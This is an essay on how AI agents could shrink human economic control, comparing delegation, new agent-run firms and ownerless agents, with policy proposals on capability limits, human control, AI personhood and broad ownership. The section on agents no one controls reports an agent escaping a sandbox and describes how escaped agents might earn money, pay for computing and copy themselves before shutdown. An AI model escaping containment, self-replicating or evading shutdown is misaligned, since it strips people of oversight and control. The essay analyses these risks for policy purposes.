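The capacity to run agents is growing 4.6-fold a year, but capacity only limits how much agents could do, so its growth rate is a bad forecast of how fast agent-run activity will grow. If activity did grow that fast, the agents' share in the model above would rise from 1% to half in about three years.

The 6.8 million estimate assumes that commercial services use only half of their computing capacity, because they need spare chips for busy periods. Much of the capacity in use goes to chatbot answers and search summaries, which involve no agent. An agent may also try five solutions and discard four, which takes five times the computing to produce one solution.

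People may be making the operating decisions even when agents do a lot of the work. Epoch found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, had recently been doubling about every month. Because the researchers still choose the projects, much of this growth is in human-run activity with better tools.

Workers also use AI for much less than it can do. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) reports on an OpenAI study of jobs especially open to automation, including bookkeeping. People in those jobs used AI for three times as many of their relevant tasks as people in less exposed jobs, but still for only a fraction of what it could do. That gap could close through tool use or delegation as well as through new agent-run firms, so the study isn't evidence for one route over the other.

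### Established firms against new ones

Established firms already have clients, money and a reputation, so newcomers need some advantage to displace them. Clayton Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation, from *The Innovator's Dilemma*, is one explanation of how they get it. Established firms usually do well with inventions that improve what they already do, but they struggle with those that require a different way of operating, because their buildings, contracts and habits suit the old way.

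AI could be either kind of invention. Erdil pointed out that companies have had trouble using AI partly because they must rearrange their work around it. An agent that could take a human worker's place would require much less rearranging, since companies already know how to bring in new staff and usually get useful work from them within six months. The more closely agents resemble employees, the easier it should be for old firms to adopt them. Patel's model of copied firms would be harder for old firms to adopt, because a long-established company can't easily become one that opens fifty identical branches in a week.

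New firms have no lasting cost advantage over old ones that use the same agents. In the earlier example, agents could serve the accounting office's 400 clients for $50,000 a year, or $125 each. A new firm would pay about the same and would also have to find clients. It can undercut the old office only until that office delegates its work to agents. The threat from new firms may therefore cause more delegation than closures, which would make expansion and adoption hard to tell apart.

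How many old offices last long enough to change over depends on how fast new firms take their clients. Suppose an office has 400 clients and needs two years to change over. If new firms take 10% of its remaining clients each year, it will still have 324 when it is ready. If they take half each year, it will have 100, which may be too few to survive.

No official statistics for 2026 seem to count firms run mainly by agents, and such firms would be hard to identify. A company with high revenue and no employees might be run by agents, but it might also be one person with many contractors. The clearest cases so far, Skyfall AI and Numica, are small, and both bought existing businesses instead of starting from nothing. That suggests clients and reputation are still harder to copy than agents. Expansion in the strict sense, where copied agents win work from firms that never delegated any to agents,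 remains possible but has not been measured as a trend.

### What people would keep

As in the adoption model, people could become richer while their share of the economy shrank. Wages might rise if customers still wanted a human for some work, and agents could make many goods cheaper. If customers stopped caring whether a human did the work, wages could fall below what people need to live on, and people would have to rely on what they owned or what the law gave them.

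Workers would have less bargaining power than after delegation. An office that hands its work to agents still needs its bookkeepers for a while, because they know which clients pay late and why last year's accounts contain a strange entry, so they can ask for something in return for their help. A firm that grew from copied agents never employed those bookkeepers and doesn't need what they know. A strike would hurt only the old office and give its clients another reason to leave.

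People would still have some influence as customers as long as agent-run firms depended on their spending. People might also control things the firms needed, such as land, power connections and licences. Besiroglu expects AI systems and people to settle any conflict by negotiation, because fighting would waste resources that both could use, and thinks people could gain access to a much larger economy. Patel answered that a negotiated deal can still be a bad one. China's Qing dynasty may have done better by accepting Britain's terms in the Opium Wars than by fighting on, but it would have been better off if the British had never come.

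## Ownership and law: what humans have that foragers lacked

The strongest objection to comparing AI with the spread of farming is that people own AI agents, the chips they run on and the firms that use them, and people write the law. Europe's foragers did not own the farmers who displaced them. They had no share in the harvest, gave the farmers no orders and wrote no laws about where new villages could go.

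But people are worse placed than foragers in one respect, because foragers could take up farming and share in its growth, while a person can't become a copied agent. People can therefore influence agent-run activity only through ownership, instructions or law. Suppose a retired teacher owns the new accounting firm staffed by copied agents. The teacher receives the profits, can tell the agents to turn away certain clients, and can sue a supplier who cheats the firm. A bookkeeper who lost a job at the old office can influence the firm only through the law.

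### The case that ownership is enough

Hanson thought ownership would protect people well even if wages collapsed. He wrote in IEEE Spectrum that the wealth of people who own land, or businesses that build, maintain or supply machines, would grow about as fast as the economy, and that a small part of that wealth should pay for a comfortable life. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he predicted that all humans would have to retire but would collectively be rich and quickly getting richer.

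If the economy doubled every 18 months, as in one of his examples, $10,000 that grew at the same rate would become about $10 million in 15 years. An owner who reinvested everything would also keep the same share of the economy. But retired people have to live on their investments. If returns only match growth and owners spend 2% of their wealth each year, their share halves about every 35 years. They would be far richer than before but would lose relative influence, even though no one had taken anything from them.

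Some goods would stay scarce. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that other people's richer descendants might outbid yours for a house with a sea view. He thinks securing survival is much easier, because interest rates have long been high and modest savings could grow to support many descendants if property rights hold.

Hanson argues that economic ties and shared law could protect people even if machines don't care about them. He points out that nobody fears a conspiracy of short people to murder tall ones, because the two groups trade, make friends and marry. Wars happen mostly between separate nations and ethnic groups, so robots that were well integrated into our economy would be unlikely to exterminate us. *Prefer Law To Values*, on Overcoming Bias, compares living among much more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills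 to offer and mostly needs the locals to respect property. Hanson thinks robots would respect ours if they kept the peace with us under the same law they used among themselves.

That condition is the weak point. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* was written by someone who was at first sceptical of Hanson's view and later came round to it somewhat. It starts from the premise that those with the power to take someone's property will do so if it is worth more to them, after the cost of stealing it, than what the owner would produce with it. Suppose an agent-run firm rents a field from a retired couple for $3,000 a year. Seizing the field would save the rent, but it might also make every other firm doubt its own leases, which could cost far more.

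The couple are safe as long as an attack on their property rights makes everyone else's less secure. That condition can fail, as it did under colonial rule, when property law protected settlers while Indigenous peoples lost their land.

### What happened to the landowners

In a May 2024 essay, Beren Millidge argues that people would lose their economic lead even if everyone obeyed the law. Humanity would live off the AI economy much as aristocrats lived off tenant farmers. Before the Industrial Revolution, landed elites owned most of the capital and controlled politics, so they should have been best placed to profit from it. But within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players or worse, often without violence.

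Millidge's first reason is that industry changed what counted as capital. Factories and railways earned more than farmland and could expand much further, and owning farmland gave nobody a claim on them. With AI, the valuable assets might be computing power, AI systems and things nobody can yet name. The British evidence partly supports this. Macmillan's *The British Aristocracy*, a textbook account, describes landowners making way for manufacturers and bankers as urban wealth grew. But the landowners lost little materially. Around the middle of the nineteenth century, over half of Britain's cultivated land still belonged to a few thousand families, and landowners dominated Parliament for most of the century.

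Millidge thinks the landowners would have found it hard to buy a share of every new industry, though they could have in principle, because most growth comes from new firms, and many of these expand by reinvesting their profits instead of raising outside money. Even today an index fund leaves out most start-ups. The argument is weaker for companies that train the largest AI models, because they spend billions of dollars on computing and have to raise money, which gives outsiders a chance to buy in. It fits an accounting firm staffed by copied agents better, since such a firm might never need an outside investor.

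Owners also can't capture all the value that others create with their capital. A landlord could charge a tenant farmer nearly all the surplus because everyone knew roughly what a field would yield. But suppose an industrialist wanted to build a mill on a field that rented for £100 a year. The landlord, who knew nothing about mills, might ask for £150 when the industrialist could have paid £1,000. The industrialist would keep the other £850 and could invest it in a second mill. Millidge expects independent AI agents to build up capital in the same way.

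These leaks compound, because newcomers earn returns on what they have already kept. Millidge argues that even a 1% leak would eventually leave the original owners with almost nothing. That is correct, but how fast this happens depends heavily on the size of the leak. If, each time the economy doubles, the old owners receive 99% of the new wealth they would need to keep their share steady, their share falls by only 0.5%. If they receive half, which is closer to Millidge's guess about real economies, it falls by a quarter.

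| Part of the needed new wealth that old owners receive | Time for their share to halve if the economy doubles every 15 years | If it doubles every 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 2,100 years | about 210 years |
| 50% | about 36 years | under 4 years |

Even in the worse case, the old owners' wealth grows by half at every doubling. Their share of total wealth falls, but Millidge expects most people in this position to live better than they do now.

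Millidge's last reason is that owners have little control over the businesses they own. Managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do and have more reason to focus on it. If AI agents managed companies, they would also think faster than the shareholders, so people could lose practical control long before they lost legal ownership.

The timing of the peers' decline is harder to reconcile with Millidge's account. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) tracked the wealth of hereditary peers using probate records, which give the value of a person's estate at death. In these records, peers' wealth did not fall during the farming depression of the late nineteenth century, either in real terms or relative to the country's wealth, and serious decline began with the Second World War. Bond and Morton, in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy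 1858–2018*, put the start just after the First World War. Part of the difference may be due to dating, since a peer who inherited in 1922 might not leave a probate record until the 1940s.

Both studies cast doubt on the idea that peers became poorer because land had become an outdated source of wealth. Bond and Morton found no link between peers' wealth and the price of farmland. Aristocrats' share of wealth shrank along with that of other rich people, in a century when governments steeply raised inheritance taxes. *Trajectories* explains the decline more by post-war politics and taxation than by anything peculiar to the aristocracy. It attributes much of the aristocracy's loss of political influence to new parties and limits on the House of Lords.

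The records could hide some of the effect Millidge describes. They miss much of the wealth that families moved into trusts, and they include new peers from business, who were much richer than the old landed families and masked a decline between the wars. Even so, voting and taxation seem to have done at least as much as industrialization to end the peers' dominance.

A bigger difference between the precedent and AI is that the wealth British landowners lost went to industrialists, other citizens and the state, so people still owned everything. Humanity's share would be diluted as the landowners' was only if AI agents kept some of the wealth themselves. If the law doesn't let AI agents own anything, any wealth today's shareholders lose would go to other people, such as the founders of agent-run firms. That could still be very bad for most people.

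### Many owners or few

If agents have many owners, most people share in the gains, but each has very little control. Millidge notes that a long chain of middlemen separates people who invest through a pension fund from the companies it invests in. The fund's members could still act together. For example, a town's pension fund that owned the new accounting firm could instruct it to train human apprentices, as long as the trustees answered to the members and could understand the agents' reports.

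If a few people own the agents, everyone else is in roughly the foragers' position. They can't join the expanding group, they don't own it and it doesn't take their instructions. The main difference is that some humans hold a great deal of power, so average human influence could look substantial while most people had almost none. A model with only two groups, people and agents, can't show this.

Most people would still have votes and legal rights, which foragers lacked. OpenAI, one of the companies that could gain such power, says in *Introducing AI Futures* that no company or oligopoly should control the economy, but this principle isn't binding. Owners can also influence the laws meant to restrain them. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI welcomed OpenAI's ideas on auditing and incident reporting but pointed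 to its executives' role in a political committee that lobbies for industry-friendly rules. Competition policy of the kind Carvalho proposes matters most in this case.

### Agents that no one controls

An agent without an owner would have to earn money, pay for computing, fix its own faults and copy itself before anyone shut it down. It is unclear whether today's agents could do all of this. Escapes are the closest thing to evidence. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI said it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent got out of a sandbox, an isolated system meant to contain it. An escaped agent would still have to run on somebody else's computers without the owner noticing, or pay for its computing.

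Without an owner to take its profits, an agent could spend all of them on copies of itself, or cut its fees close to cost and win clients from firms whose owners expected a profit. But it would need a bank account, a contract with a data centre and customers, and a person could refuse to deal with it at each of these points.

Millidge sees little commercial reason to build such agents, since a company earns more from agents that follow its instructions. They could still arise by mistake, through malice, or as companies gradually give agents more freedom. In a large and varied population, agents that copied themselves would become more common, somewhat as cancer cells do. Millidge therefore wants to prevent AI populations that can replicate, trade and support themselves, while allowing agents that carry out limited tasks for people. As a fallback, people would need enough reliable AI systems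 of their own to stop runaway agents from gaining much power.

Suppose, in the growth model, that uncontrolled agents start with a millionth of all activity and that their continuous growth rate is 1 a year higher than that of the rest. They would account for half of all activity in about 14 years. Cutting their starting share by 90% would delay this by only 2.3 years, while halving their growth advantage would delay it by another 14. Preventing every escape would be best, but if some are bound to happen, making it hard for escaped agents to earn money and copy themselves matters more than reducing the number of escapes.

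In this case all of humanity would be in the foragers' position. No human could instruct the agents or collect their profits, and the law would constrain the agents only if people could enforce it or the agents had their own reasons to obey it.

### Which route each proposal affects

Current proposals for keeping people in control act on different parts of the problem.

| Proposal | Delegation by existing organisations | New firms with copied agents | Agents no one controls |
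|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on capability | Slows it where the work needs better agents | Slows them in the same way, but doesn't limit copies | Makes them less able to support themselves |
| Human control of decisions | Keeps some decisions with people | Works only if the rules cover firms with no staff | Bans them, but someone has to find them |
| No legal personhood for AI | Little effect | Little effect while people own the firms | Makes it harder to hold money or sign contracts |
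| Broad ownership of capital | Spreads the gains | Spreads the gains | No direct effect |

### Limits on capability

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents these limits as serving the same aim as building AI, which is to give people more power over their lives. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards.

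OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. According to Constantin, the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. OpenAI doesn't specify where to set this limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

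A shared limit would address the competitive pressure that puts careful companies at a disadvantage. OpenAI says that its pause in September did it real harm. Getting all the leading developers to agree to a limit is hard, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would discover this.

The test for passing a limit is also uncertain. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, found significant limitations in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems. If companies had to supply such proof, none could pass now, but a weaker test might not restrain them much.

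Even a well-enforced limit on how capable each agent can be would not stop ordinary expansion, because it would not limit how many copies a firm can run. Bookkeeping doesn't require superintelligence, so the old accounting office could lose all its clients to agents well below the limit.

### Human control of decisions

The British government made a broader proposal on the same day. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. People would have to be able to tell when AI was going wrong and step in. Developers would disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check their work. The public should also be confident that AI served good purposes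 and was kept from bad actors.

Burnham's main worry is AI that improves itself without human direction, so the proposal bears most directly on agents that no one controls. It does less for people who own no agents, because the principle doesn't specify which humans should have control. A firm with one human owner and a million agents could satisfy it completely. Speed is another problem, since Hanson expected organisations run by fast machine minds to push aside slow human committees and regulators.

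California's No Robo Bosses Act is narrower and easier to enforce. According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), it bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If an employer relies mainly on one, a human must corroborate the result, and the worker must receive a notice and can ask what data the employer used. Hale (2026) reported on 1 October, in *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, that Newsom had signed it.

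The Act slows one kind of delegation by keeping a person involved in dismissals, but that person can still decide to close the whole bookkeeping desk because agents are cheaper. Like any rule about existing staff, the Act hardly affects expansion.

### Legal personhood

Several American states have tried to stop AI from owning property. An Ohio bill would declare AI systems nonsentient, deny them legal personhood, and prohibit them from owning property, leading a business or bearing liability (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). A Kentucky proposal would also prevent anyone from using AI as a shield against criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) counts at least nine state legislatures that have introduced or passed such measures, which are law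 in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah.

In theory, such laws would stop the leak that Millidge fears, because every asset would still belong to a person or a company. They would also hinder an escaped agent. But they would be hard to enforce, because an agent could run a company whose human director signed whatever it drafted, or move its business to a country with looser rules. Hanson thought that cheap robots would be so profitable that anything short of harsh global enforcement would create a large black market. He expected many robots to exist regardless of the law, perhaps as property, as illegals, or as free minds who could face eviction if they didn't pay their rent.

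Some scholars think denying rights to AI is dangerous. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law puts people and advanced AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. They propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and bring claims for harm, as companies can. Guive also argues, in *The case for AI property rights*, that an AI system with wages and property would have something to lose from a revolt.

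As an invented example of how this could work, suppose each side gets 10 from peace, 12 from attacking a peaceful opponent, nothing from being attacked while peaceful, and 3 if both attack. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If contract and property rights let the two sides trade, and trade raises the value of peace to 15, neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner. But these rights don't create trust, and each side would still do better to attack if it expected the other to.

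The argument depends on agents having lasting goals of their own and enough power to fight for them. Such agents might obey a law against AI ownership only until they were strong enough to ignore it. If agents lack those goals or that power, property rights would add little safety and would let wealth pass from humans to AIs. Rights could therefore make conflict less likely but relative disempowerment more likely.

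The Regulatory Review instead criticizes these laws as premature because they permanently settle a question about AI's status that researchers are still studying. Legislators could avoid much of that problem by treating property ownership separately from consciousness. Companies own property although nobody thinks they are conscious, so a state could bar AI systems from owning property for practical reasons without declaring that they can never have experiences that matter.

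### Broad ownership of capital

In an MIT IDE interview, Hanson advised making sure that everyone has assets or insurance to cover their needs before machines replace human labour. This would change who benefits without slowing either route. For example, a bookkeeper who lost a job to agents would receive some of the profits the agents earned.

Faster growth would reduce the capital each person needed. Replacing a wage of $40,000 takes $1 million at a return of 4%, but only $100,000 at 40%. An owner who spent the whole return would keep the same income, but their $100,000 would become a smaller part of a growing economy, and their share of influence would shrink too.

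The assets would also have to be the right ones, since a fund that held only established companies could miss the new agent-run firms taking their business. Similarly, an insurer that could pay a few thousand displaced bookkeepers might fail if most workers claimed at once.

People might also sell their assets. If every resident received shares in the town's agent-run firms, those with urgent bills would sell first, and a few buyers could end up with most of the votes. Rules against selling would prevent that but would also stop people from raising money when they needed it most. A public fund could hold the shares together and pay everyone a dividend, though residents would then depend on whoever ran the fund. Hanson thought the change could take as little as five years once it began, so people would need to own the assets or have the insurance before then.
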